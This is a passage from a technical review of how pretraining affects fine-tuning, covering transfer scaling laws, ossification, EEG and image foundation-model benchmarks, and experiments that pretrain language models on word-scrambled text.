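Dividing both sides by *D*<sub>F</sub> gives a multiplier, *D*<sub>T</sub>/*D*<sub>F</sub>, which is the same quantity as Newell and Deng's utility. For a model with 40 million parameters, the law gives these values:

| Python used for fine-tuning | Extra Python that pretraining is worth | Multiplier |
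|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 216 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

Pretraining is worth 2.3 times as much Python in the last row as in the first, but the fine-tuning data increase a hundredfold. The multiplier, or pretraining's worth relative to the fine-tuning data, falls by a factor of 6.6 for each tenfold increase in *D*<sub>F</sub>, because *D*<sub>F</sub> appears in it with an exponent of −0.82. When a learning curve flattens as a power law, improvement depends on the multiplier, so an extra 142 million characters would greatly improve a model that has seen 300,000 but barely improve one that has seen billions.

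The formula is a rough guide. In Hernandez and colleagues' plot for the 40-million-parameter model, the multiplier at 300,000 characters is about 1,000, twice what the fitted law gives. Training on the smallest datasets also finished during the planned learning-rate warm-up, so the schedule may have distorted the result.

Hernandez and colleagues fitted the law only where the fine-tuning data came to at most a tenth of *D*(*N*), the amount of Python that brings a model of size *N* to 99 per cent of the performance it would have with unlimited Python. All three rows of the table should qualify, since in one comparison across model sizes the researchers treat 300 million characters as scarce data, ten times the largest amount in the table. However, the boundary came from a noisy fit, and the law fits badly outside it.

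Model size matters more with pretraining than when training from scratch. With a fixed amount of Python data, models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size, while pretrained models kept improving as they grew. Under the scaling law, a model ten times larger gains 2.4 times as much from the same pretraining, about the same increase as from a hundred times more fine-tuning data. Newell and Deng's larger image network also gained more from pretraining than their smaller one.

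Most of the benefit of pretraining on web text was transfer from English, although the text also contained some Python. The larger models, before any fine-tuning, did as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 per cent of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added exactly that much Python to the pretraining data. If the original result had come from Python already in the text, the addition should have doubled the effective data. Instead, it multiplied the effective data by 4.5, so the original text must have held much less than 0.3 per cent Python. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, *k* rose to 210,000 and *α* fell to 0.096, with *β* unchanged.

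Hernandez and colleagues also used the law to guess why very large models can learn from a few examples in a prompt. For a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, pretraining on text would be worth about 370 million characters of Python when the model has seen only one character of it. With 300 characters, roughly a few short examples, it would be worth 2.8 times as much. They rightly call this estimate speculative, because it extrapolates the law by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data, and treats examples in a prompt as if the model had been fine-tuned on them.

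### Ossification

Pretraining can hurt when fine-tuning data are plentiful, although the law, in which every term is positive, implies that it always helps. When Hernandez and colleagues gave models of about a million parameters more than 100 million characters of Python, training from scratch beat fine-tuning. The pretrained models stayed behind even with 10 or 100 times *D*(*N*). Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification: pretraining seems to harden the weights so that they no longer adapt well to new data. A permanently worse pretrained network is a fourth outcome, in addition to the three that Newell and Deng described.

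Ossification is hard to explain if pretraining acts as a Bayesian prior, because enough data should erase the influence of any prior that does not rule out the truth. A pretrained network that never catches up with one trained from scratch has presumably been given enough data but failed to learn from it. The problem is then the optimisation, which starts from weights that training cannot easily move to a good solution.

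The evidence for ossification is weaker than the name suggests. Hernandez and colleagues reused training settings from earlier work on training from scratch on natural language, and they think tuning matters more when data are abundant. They suggest that better settings might let the pretrained models recover, but they did not test this. They saw the effect in small models and say that large ones may behave differently. Where they saw the effect, the learning curves also lie almost on top of each other, so a tiny difference in loss becomes a large difference in effective data. Pretraining also reduced the accuracy of Zoph and colleagues' detectors when they had all the labels and strong augmentation. This makes ossification more plausible as a general effect, but it does not show that hardened weights were the cause.

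### What more pretraining buys

Hernandez and colleagues fixed the amount of pretraining and had only one target, Python. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied both. Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, used Pythia, a family of language models released together with copies saved at intervals during pretraining. Fifteen saved copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the last from step 143,000, were fine-tuned on subsets of five datasets, in 750 runs altogether. The formula that fitted best came from earlier work on images:

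*L*(*p*, *f*) = (*A p*<sup>−*α*</sup> + *G*) × *f*<sup>−*β*</sup> + *E*

*L* is the loss on held-out data, *p* the number of pretraining steps and *f* the number of fine-tuning examples. *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponents *α* and *β* are not the ones in Hernandez and colleagues' law. The term *A p*<sup>−*α*</sup> in the brackets shrinks as pretraining goes on, but *G* does not. Barnett calls *G* the transfer gap. The larger it is, the more the model must learn from the task data, however long it pretrains.

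For each dataset, the next table uses the fitted values to compare two ways of reducing the part of the loss that training can remove: pretraining forever and doubling the fine-tuning data. Both start from the last saved copy of the model.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap *G* | Cut from endless further pretraining | Cut from doubling the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia of an invented world | 2.57 | 2% | 8% |
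| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 7% | 8% |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 18% | 10% |
| Genome of a cat | 0.55 | 2% | 15% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 20% | 4% |

For the invented encyclopedia, no further pretraining could do as much as a second batch of examples. This makes sense, since nobody can learn the biographies of fictional people from the web. For mathematics papers, which resemble a good deal of the pretraining data, the balance is reversed. (The 20 per cent there is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for *G* runs from 0 to 0.17.)

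The cat genome has one of the smallest fitted transfer gaps, although DNA looks nothing like English and Barnett expected a large gap. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure that a language model can learn, which leaves little loss for the gap to account for. Its *E*, at 2.68, is the highest of the five. *G* therefore reflects how much there is to learn in a dataset as well as how far it is from the pretraining data, so a small *G* does not show that two kinds of data are close.

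Barnett's law and Hernandez and colleagues' law disagree about whether the value of extra pretraining depends on the size of the fine-tuning dataset. Barnett's law implies that if two copies of the model with different amounts of pretraining reach the same loss, the ratio between their fine-tuning datasets is the same at every dataset size. On the invented encyclopedia, pretraining for 143,000 steps instead of 1,000 is worth as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by about 70, whether the user has 10 examples or 1,000. (The true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 230, given the uncertainty in *β* alone.) In Hernandez and colleagues' law, the multiplier falls steeply as the fine-tuning dataset grows.

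The laws can both be right within their own ranges. Hernandez and colleagues compare pretraining with no pretraining, whereas Barnett's data show the effect of further pretraining on a model that has already had some. Barnett's formula breaks down when extrapolated to no pretraining. For the invented encyclopedia, it would give a loss above 100 even with 1,000 examples, whereas a model guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11. The formula is therefore unsuitable for estimating the value of pretraining over training from scratch. Barnett also did not vary model size, so the data do not test *β* = 0.38, the most useful number in Hernandez and colleagues' law.

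### When the gap widens with more labels

A study of brain recordings found the opposite. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and several groups have pretrained networks on thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (September 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of ten such models. They also trained each architecture from random weights on the same task data. They repeated this with 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the labelled training data, using the same test recordings each time.

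Pretraining gained only 0.4 points on average with 2 per cent of the labels, and this gain grew with the number of labels, to 8.2 points at 100 per cent. From 25 per cent upwards, all ten models did better with pretraining. Newell and Deng's results, by contrast, imply that the gain should have been largest at 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives the network general features of brain signals, and that connecting these to a particular task takes a fair number of labels.

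Another, simpler reason may be that when labels are very scarce and the signal is noisy, both networks do little better than guessing, so their scores are close. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a network must identify which of three things a person was doing while controlling a cursor, so guessing would score 33 per cent. ATCNet, a specialised network trained from scratch, scored 40 per cent with 2 per cent of the data and only 50 per cent with all of it. Leaf diseases are much easier, since a network can score far above chance from a handful of leaves. If this explanation is right, the gap between pretraining and training from scratch is small when there are too few labels to learn anything or enough to learn everything, and largest in between. Similarly, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that their pretrained prior gained most over ordinary fine-tuning at intermediate dataset sizes. The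 EEG datasets may be too small for the gap to start shrinking.

The EEG result cannot be converted into a number of labelled examples. At the full budget, there are no more data to help the networks trained from scratch catch up, so *n̂* is unknown. A widening gap in points also does not mean that pretraining is worth more labels, relative to those in hand, at 100 per cent of the budget than at 2 per cent. On a nearly flat part of a learning curve, a gap of 0.4 points can correspond to a lot of data.

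Averages over tasks also hide cases where pretraining hurts performance. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), the pretrained model LUNA did worse on the APAVA dataset after full fine-tuning than the same network started from random weights. The gap appeared at all three learning rates in a matched comparison, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't explain it.

Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (November 2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the gain from pretraining by task. They compared 23 pretrained configurations with randomly initialised copies on 34 datasets, freezing the networks and training only a small classifier on top. They scored the results with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Pretraining added 0.162 for sleep stages, 0.105 for clinical diagnosis and 0.029 for motor imagery, in which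 a person imagines moving a limb. It added nothing for the brain's brief responses to events. When they fully fine-tuned one of the models on up to 6,000 recording segments per dataset, the pretrained and random versions improved by almost the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the advantage lasts at the full budget.

In a further comparison, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues gave both classifiers a set of standard EEG measurements, such as the strength of the signal at each frequency. The average benefit of pretraining then fell from 0.070 to 0.002. Most of that benefit was therefore available from these measurements, which require no extra labels.

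They also trained EEGNet, a small network designed for EEG, from scratch on the same data. For motor imagery, it scored 0.41, against an average of 0.10 for the frozen pretrained networks, and the fully fine-tuned model did no better than EEGNet. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned many more pretrained models and found that these beat specialised networks on most tasks, so the choice of pretrained model may explain some of the difference. But both studies show why comparing a pretrained model with an identical network started from random weights can overstate the benefit of pretraining. A laboratory deciding whether to label more recordings needs to compare the pretrained model with the best small network it could train instead.

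## Do differently pretrained image models end up equal when labels are plentiful?

A grower who has decided to use a pretrained network still has to pick one. Most of the evidence so far doesn't help with that choice because it compares pretraining with no pretraining. Das and colleagues compared two pretrained models, which nearly tied on 41,595 plant images, but one had started from the other's weights. Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, ran a much larger test with unrelated models, training more than 4,000 networks to measure how much the source of the pretraining images matters.

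### Seven sources, nine tasks

Entezari and colleagues kept the image network (a ResNet-50) and the training method (CLIP) fixed and varied the source of the pictures. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors. The seven sources were Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, two collections of captioned web images called Conceptual Captions, and LAION, which comes from a general crawl of the web. In the main comparison, each source supplied about 2.7 million pictures with captions.

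They then fine-tuned all the weights of each image network on nine classification tasks, using 1, 5, 10 and 20 labelled images per class and finally the full training set. The tasks included everyday objects in tiny pictures (CIFAR-100), textures (DTD), breeds of cat and dog, clip art, satellite images and diseased cassava leaves. For each task and each number of labels, they computed a normalised gap:

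gap = (accuracy with the best source − accuracy with the worst source) / accuracy with the best source

When results were pooled across the tasks, this gap was clear with a few images per class and had mostly closed on the full datasets. Replacing CLIP with SimCLR, which uses no captions, gave the same pattern.

With few labels, the best pretraining source was often the one whose pictures resembled those in the task. Reddit pictures did best on cats and dogs, and "cat" and "dog" are among the most common words in Reddit captions. Shutterstock pictures, whose captions are full of words like "pattern" and "texture", did best on textures. Wikipedia's pictures, which are mostly of buildings, maps and places, usually came last.

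On the full training sets, accuracy averaged over the nine tasks was 65.73 per cent from scratch, 79.52 with the worst source and 82.39 with the best. Pretraining on even the worst source therefore added 13.8 points, and using the best source instead added another 2.9. Because the researchers picked the best and worst sources separately for each task, no single source could beat another by more than 2.9 points on average.

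The table lists seven of the tasks, ordered by the number of training images per class. The last column is the share of the worst source's errors that the best source avoids.

| Task | Images per class (about) | From scratch | Worst source | Best source | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 30 | 55.3 | 82.4 | 86.9 | 26% |
| DTD (textures) | 40 | 44.62 | 61.06 | 68.56 | 19% |
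| Cats and dogs | 100 | 68.0 | 83.2 | 87.8 | 28% |
| Clip art | 100 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 72.4 | 11% |
| Photographs (DomainNet) | 350 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 72.82 | 81.62 | 83.71 | 11% |
| Cassava leaves | 3,400 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 4% |

On the satellite images and the photographs from wildlife cameras, which also have many images per class, the gap was at most 2.1 points.

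The exceptions to convergence are the tasks at the top of the table. On textures, the best source still leads by 7.5 points even with every training image. The full texture set has only about 40 images per class, so it is closer to a few-shot task than to a data-rich one. Cassava is close to the grower's problem, and there the choice of source made a difference of half a point. Deshpande and colleagues found larger differences on cassava, but they compared a more varied set of models. None of the seven sources here specialised in plants.

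### How much of the shrinkage comes from the measure?

The normalised gap shrinks with more labels even when the models stay the same number of points apart, because its denominator, the best model's accuracy, grows. Suppose the best model leads the worst by 5 points at every label budget. If the best model's accuracy is 25 per cent with one image per class and 85 per cent on the full set, the normalised gap falls from 0.20 to 0.06, a drop of about 70 per cent.

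The gap in points can also understate the difference between models as accuracy nears its ceiling, as it did for Mohanty and colleagues' leaf networks. On CIFAR-100, the best source beats the worst by only 2.1 points but makes 11 per cent fewer errors. Comparing errors can mislead too, when accuracy is low. If two models scored 10 and 20 per cent with one label per class, the better one would also make 11 per cent fewer errors, even though it was twice as accurate.

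The odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, treat both ends of the accuracy scale alike. Kornblith and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds for this reason. At 10 and 20 per cent accuracy, the odds are 0.11 and 0.25, a ratio of 2.25. At 81.62 and 83.71 per cent, they are 4.44 and 5.14, a ratio of 1.16. Measured by odds, the two models in this example are much closer together at the higher accuracies.

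The table gives some independent support for real convergence. The share of errors avoided doesn't automatically shrink as accuracy rises, yet it falls from about a quarter on the tasks with the fewest images per class to 4 per cent on cassava. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than following one task along its whole learning curve, but it suggests that the ceiling explains only part of the shrinkage.

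Another weakness is that Entezari and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate and other settings for each network and task, then reported the one that scored best on the test images. This inflates every model's score, probably most for models whose accuracy varies a lot with the settings. With few labels the effect could be big. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pretrained model's accuracy on a satellite-image task with a single label per class ranged from about 20 to over 60 per cent depending on the learning rates. If choosing settings this way helped the weaker pretraining sources most, the real few-shot gaps are wider than the reported ones, and the contrast with the full training sets is sharper.

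That newer work supports the few-shot half of the finding. Luo and colleagues compared pretrained models and adaptation methods on thousands of small tasks from ten datasets and found that the choice of pretrained model mattered most. Elaborate adaptation methods had almost no practical advantage over plain full fine-tuning.

### Does better pretraining keep helping?

The seven sources were all about the same size. Entezari and colleagues also tried a model pretrained on 2 billion LAION pictures, over 700 times as many. Its lead was largest with few labels. The lead shrank on the full datasets but did not disappear, and CIFAR-100 benefited especially. The extra pictures helped little on Caltech-101 and on cats and dogs.

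Some of the lasting lead may come from the network's design, which weakens this as evidence for the value of more pictures. The model trained on 2 billion pictures was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The models trained on fewer pictures were ResNet-50s.

The content of the pretraining data could also matter more than the quantity. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and a network pretrained on its 1.2 million labelled pictures beat the LAION model on cats and dogs by a wide margin, although the LAION model was pretrained on roughly 2,000 times as many pictures. On textures, ordinary photographs and clip art, pretraining on LAION took all 2 billion pictures to match or pass pretraining on ImageNet.

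In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) studied why extra pretraining helps some tasks and not others by holding the number of task labels fixed and examining what happens as pretrained models improve. They gathered results from more than 4,800 experiments with image networks of ten million to ten billion parameters. The networks were pretrained to classify images from either JFT, a Google collection of 303 million labelled images, or ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million. For most tasks, the researchers froze the network and trained a linear classifier on 1 to 25 images per class.

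As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on the new tasks rose more and more slowly and levelled off well below 100 per cent. Abnar and colleagues fitted the best models with

*e*<sub>task</sub> = *k* (*e*<sub>pre</sub>)<sup>*α*</sup> + *e*<sub>IR</sub>

Here *e*<sub>pre</sub> is the error on the pretraining task and *e*<sub>task</sub> is the error on the new one. The constants *k* and *α* depend on the pair of tasks and on the number of labels. *e*<sub>IR</sub> is the task error that would remain if the pretraining error were zero. With invented values of *k* = 1, *α* = 2 and *e*<sub>IR</sub> = 0.10, raising pretraining accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent cuts the task error by 9 points, while raising it from 70 to 80 per cent cuts it by only 5.

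The remaining error depends on more than the difficulty of the new task and the ambiguity of its labels. For the same task, *e*<sub>IR</sub> changed with the pretraining dataset and fell as the number of labels rose, and neither would happen if it came from the task alone. Abnar and colleagues found a more specific cause by training classifiers on the outputs of different layers. For tasks close to the pretraining data, such as ImageNet, the last layers gave the best features. For microscope images of bowel tissue, a classifier on the fifth or sixth layer beat one on the last. Better pretraining mostly improved the later layers, whose features didn't help with the tissue task.

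Even when labels are scarce, a better pretrained model scores higher only if the task uses the features that make it better. With 25 labels per class, a good pretrained network and an excellent one can score the same on tissue images because they differ in features that the task doesn't need.

No single pretrained model was best on every task. Among models with similar pretraining accuracy, the best model for one task could do much worse on another task than the best model for that task. Increasing the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, on the last layer used in pretraining eventually lowered accuracy on JFT but improved it on several of the new tasks, and the best value differed from task to task.

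Researchers had trained most of these networks for other purposes, so the collection isn't a controlled experiment. Abnar and colleagues also ran smaller controlled experiments, varying model size, the amount of pretraining data and the length of training. Changing any of these moved a model along the same curve. The levels at which the curves flatten are extrapolations to perfect pretraining accuracy, which no model came near, so the flattening is better established than the exact figures. The results are mostly for frozen networks, which cannot learn features they lack. That may be why the LAION model whose weights were all free to change could still gain from its huge pretraining set when many of these models did not.

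### Models that change places

Entezari and colleagues used much the same kind of pretraining task for all their data sources. When the task differs between two models, the one that performs better with few labels can be the worse of the two with many.

Masked autoencoders and masked Siamese networks, for example, both learn from unlabelled images and hide part of each one, but they train the network to do different tasks.

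A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides about three-quarters of an image's patches. The main network, the encoder, processes the visible patches, and a small second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels. Predicting them well requires a representation with a lot of local detail. For the grower's photographs, that would include the veins and brown spots but also the grain of the bench, because errors on the bench add as much to the training loss as errors on the leaf.

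A masked Siamese network (MSN) never reconstructs anything. Assran, Caron and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning*, made two altered versions of each picture, by cropping it, flipping it, blurring it and changing its colours, then hid patches in one of them. The network turns each version into a representation and compares it with a set of learned prototypes:

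*p* = softmax(*z* · *q* / *τ*)

*z* is the representation and *q* is the list of prototypes. Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and *τ* controls how sharply those probabilities concentrate on the closest prototypes. Training pushes the probabilities for the damaged version towards those for the intact one, so the network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. Pictures that Assran and colleagues generated from the representations kept the object but varied in background, pose and lighting.

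They then tested both kinds of model on ImageNet, with the same size of vision transformer:

| Labelled images per class | MAE | MSN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 49.8 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 58.9 |
| 5 | 40.5 | 65.5 |
| All (about 1,300) | 83.6 | 83.4 |

MSN leads MAE by 42 points at one image per class but trails it by 0.2 on the full set. This reversal does not depend on the choice of measure. The procedures differed a little, since the first three MSN scores come from a linear classifier on frozen features, while MAE had its last block fine-tuned at 2 and 5 images per class. If anything, this favoured MAE, because Assran and colleagues report that it benefits from partial fine-tuning at this size. On the full set, where they fine-tuned all the weights, eight pretraining methods scored between 83.2 and 84.2 per cent.

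MSN's advantage with few labels depends on how the two versions of each picture are altered during pretraining. In a separate test with about 13 labels per class, Assran and colleagues pretrained a network on versions that were identical apart from the hidden patches. Accuracy was 7.0 per cent, because the network had matched pictures by their colours and learned little else. Changing the colours raised accuracy to 48.7 per cent, and adding crops, flips and blur raised it to 52.3 per cent. But colour helps to tell rust from blight on leaves, so pretraining that teaches a network to ignore colour may discard information that the grower needs. Fine-tuning on many leaves could restore it, but fine-tuning on five probably couldn't.

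A gap of 0.2 points on the full set is close enough to call a tie. Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024) report a clearer reversal in *MIM-Refiner*. They compared larger models, including data2vec 2.0 and Mugs. Data2vec 2.0 learns by predicting another network's representation of the hidden patches, while Mugs, like MSN, learns to match altered versions of a picture. They also built a refined version of data2vec 2.0 by briefly training the finished model further on the same unlabelled pictures, this time to give similar representations to similar pictures.

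| Labelled ImageNet images per class | Mugs | data2vec 2.0 | data2vec 2.0, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 24.1 | 61.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 58.8 | 69.6 |
| 5 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| About 13 | 76.2 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| About 130 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| All (about 1,300) | 85.2 | 86.6 | 86.7 |

Mugs leads by 29 points with one image per class and trails by 1.4 with all the images. In between, it falls behind at 5 images, regains the lead at 13 and loses it again by 130. The final gap equals about 9 per cent of Mugs's errors, close to the difference between the best and worst sources on CIFAR-100.

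The reversal is stronger on photographs of animal and plant species. Alkin and colleagues fine-tuned an MAE model and Mugs on 1, 5 and 10 images per species from the iNaturalist 2018 collection. MAE scored 7.1, 51.6 and 68.9 per cent and Mugs 19.5, 53.2 and 66.9, so MAE had overtaken Mugs by 10 images. After fine-tuning on the full collection, data2vec 2.0 reached 81.0 per cent and Mugs, a model of the same size, reached 76.9, even though a one-shot test would have favoured Mugs.

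Alkin and colleagues trace the poor few-shot scores of masked models to the network's last layers. The decoder is deliberately small, so in a large model the last blocks of the encoder take over part of the reconstruction. The most useful features for classification then sit in the middle of the network, while the final output is better suited to filling in pixels. Masked models also spread their attention over the whole picture and need labels to focus it on the relevant parts. With plenty of labels, fine-tuning rewrites the last blocks and refocuses the attention, but it can't do this with one label per class.

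The refined model is the best evidence for this account. Refining changed what the late layers produced, and it raised one-shot accuracy by 37.6 points but full-data accuracy by only 0.1. The two versions share a design, a pretraining set and most of their training history, so this is also one of the cleanest cases of fine-tuning on plentiful labels removing almost all the effect of a difference in pretraining. It also shows that few-shot accuracy need not come at the expense of accuracy with many labels. Mugs lacked something that the masked models had learned, and fine-tuning on all of ImageNet did not fully supply it.

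### Galaxies and fish embryos

In most of these experiments, the task images look much like the pretraining images. Specialised images are a harder test. *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced a self-supervised method that works on small collections of images and tested it on Galaxy10, which has about 11,000 training images of ten types of galaxy. The paper compared small networks pretrained on the galaxy images, without their labels, with DINOv2 and DINOv3, two leading general-purpose vision models pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy after full fine-tuning for DINOv2, DINOv3 and one of the galaxy networks.

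| Labelled images per type | Pretrained on galaxies | DINOv3 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4 | 24.7 | 21.1 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 44.7 | 36.2 |
| 100 | 75.3 | 69.9 | 60.8 |
| 1,000 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 75.6 |
| All | 82.7 | 81.6 | 78.3 |

With more labels, the galaxy network's lead over DINOv3 grows from 5 points to 15 and then shrinks to 1. As with the EEG recordings, the lead is probably small at first because no model does well with so few labels. The share of DINOv3's errors that the galaxy network avoids also rises, from 6 per cent to 27, and falls back to 6, so the convergence was not caused by accuracy nearing its ceiling. With all the labels, the lead was 1.1 points when the whole network was fine-tuned and 5.1 when only a linear classifier was trained on top of the frozen network. Full fine-tuning also closed the gap much further in the plant experiments of Das and colleagues.

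The network designs differ here too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining pictures. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are more alike, as both are small vision transformers trained on ordinary photographs. DINOv3 led by 8.5 points with ten images per type and by 3.3 points with all the labels, roughly 1,100 images per type. That smaller lead still meant 15 per cent fewer errors than DINOv2.

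*Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in microscope images of fish embryos. The best network, pretrained without labels on a collection of embryo images called EmbryoNet, reached 70.2 per cent accuracy with labels for about 168 embryos and 88.0 per cent with labels for about 1,700. The self-supervised networks' advantage shrank as the researchers added labels, but the EmbryoNet network stayed ahead at every limited number of labels they tried.

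In the embryo study, the researchers fine-tuned each network at five learning rates. With the fewest labels, the network pretrained on ImageNet's labels failed to learn at two of the five, while the accuracy of the self-supervised networks varied much less across the five rates. Entezari and colleagues' method would hide this difference because it reports only the best setting, but the difference matters to someone who has 168 labelled embryos and cannot tell in advance which learning rate will work.

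## Can fine-tuning supply language structure that pretraining missed?

Photograph collections differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what a poorer pretraining set lacked, or whether fine-tuning supplied it. Text allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can remove one kind of structure from the pretraining data and leave the rest. In English the obvious candidate is word order, which is the only difference between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tested models pretrained on text with its word order removed.

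### Pretraining on scrambled sentences

Sinha and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. They trained one version on the text as written and another on text in which they had shuffled the words of every sentence so that no word kept its original place. For example, "All species of Datura are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers" became "seeds and species of poisonous, Datura their are All flowers. especially".

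Both versions then went through full fine-tuning on unscrambled task data, as did a third network that started from random weights. The table shows their accuracy on seven tasks and the approximate size of each public training set. The last column is the gain from scrambled pretraining as a share of the gain from normal pretraining. On MNLI, normal pretraining beat the random start by 20.4 points and scrambled pretraining beat it by 16.9, or 83 per cent of the normal gain.

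| Task | Training examples | Normal | Scrambled | Random start | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply or contradict another?) | 393,000 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 65.7 | 83% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 364,000 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 98% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 105,000 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 89% |
| SST-2 (is a film review favourable?) | 67,000 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 82.0 | 72% |
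| PAWS (do two sentences with the same words mean the same?) | 49,000 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 56.6 | 87% |
| MRPC (are two news sentences paraphrases?) | 3,700 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 84% |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 2,500 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 53.0 | 75% |

Scrambling lowered scores by 3.3 points on average, and omitting pretraining lowered them far more. The last column probably overstates the benefit of pretraining a little, because the randomly initialised network was trained with learning rates suited to pretrained models and might have scored higher with rates chosen for it.

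Most of the benefit of pretraining came from learning which words occur together. Sinha and colleagues also pretrained a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removed this information. It scored 18 points lower than the normal model on average. Shuffling words across stretches of 512 tokens, instead of within sentences, gave an intermediate score of 77.6 per cent on MNLI.

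How much a task loses from scrambling clearly depends on what it demands as well as on how many training examples it has. RTE, which has a small training set, has the largest loss, 5.1 points, and QQP, with 364,000 examples, has the smallest, 0.2. But MRPC loses 3.0 points with 3,700 examples, and MNLI loses 3.4 with a hundred times as many. CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English, should depend most on grammar, but its scores varied too much between runs to show how much scrambling lowered them. It is also not part of the average, because Sinha and colleagues scored it as a correlation with human judgements, not as an accuracy.

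### Where did the word order come from?

A small drop in performance could mean that the tasks don't need word order, or that the model pretrained on scrambled text learned word order during fine-tuning. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues scrambled the fine-tuning data too, then tested on normal text.

| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning text | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 |
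| Normal | Scrambled | 83.0 | 72.0 |
| Scrambled | Normal | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Scrambled | Scrambled | 79.9 | 73.3 |

On MNLI, the model that never saw a sentence in its proper order still scored 80 per cent, so most of the task can be done from the words alone. PAWS is different. Its builders paired sentences such as "trains from Leeds to York" and "trains from York to Leeds", which contain the same words, and there the scrambled model scored 16 points higher when its fine-tuning data were in normal order. It can hardly have got that from anywhere except the fine-tuning data. (Switching from scrambled training text to normal test text might lower scores by itself, but a general penalty of that kind would have shown up on MNLI as well.)

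The normal model's pretraining also helped it little on PAWS when fine-tuning did not reward the use of word order. After fine-tuning on scrambled text, the two models scored about the same, although their scores varied by 7 to 14 points between runs.

However, the scrambled model already had some information about word order before fine-tuning. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) trained a linear probe to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training pairs, the probe was right 80 per cent of the time for the normal model and 72 per cent for the scrambled one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

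They traced the leak to several sources. RoBERTa splits rarer words into fragments, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before this splitting, so each word's fragments stayed together and in order. Short sentences also keep some original neighbours by chance, as with "species of" and "seeds and" in the *Datura* example. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the fragments instead of whole words in small models, some information about order remained, because some words are more common in short sentences.

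This leak affects what we can credit fine-tuning with teaching. A transformer like RoBERTa gets information about a token's position only from its position embedding, a list of numbers attached to each place in the sequence. Sinha and colleagues pretrained a model on normal text without these embeddings, and it scored 57.2 on PAWS, about the same as the randomly initialized model. Ravishankar and colleagues then gave that model position embeddings just before fine-tuning. Scores improved on only one of five tasks, MNLI, where adding random noise also helped. So fine-tuning did not teach a network to use positions from scratch, even with 393,000 examples. It could teach normal English word order to a model that had already learned to use positions by pretraining on scrambled text.

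### Tests with no fine-tuning

The damage is much easier to see without further training. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. A tester can mask the verb and check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". On a set of such sentences, Sinha and colleagues found that the normal model chose the right verb 91 per cent of the time and the scrambled model 59 per cent, where guessing gives 50. On a second set, the scores were 88 and 71. On a third, made of grammatical nonsense sentences with random words swapped in, both models scored about 68 and varied widely between runs.

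The model pretrained on randomly drawn words scored 65 per cent on the first set, higher than the scrambled model, even though it gave almost no probability to either form of the verb. Scores near 60 are therefore not good evidence of even a weak knowledge of grammar.

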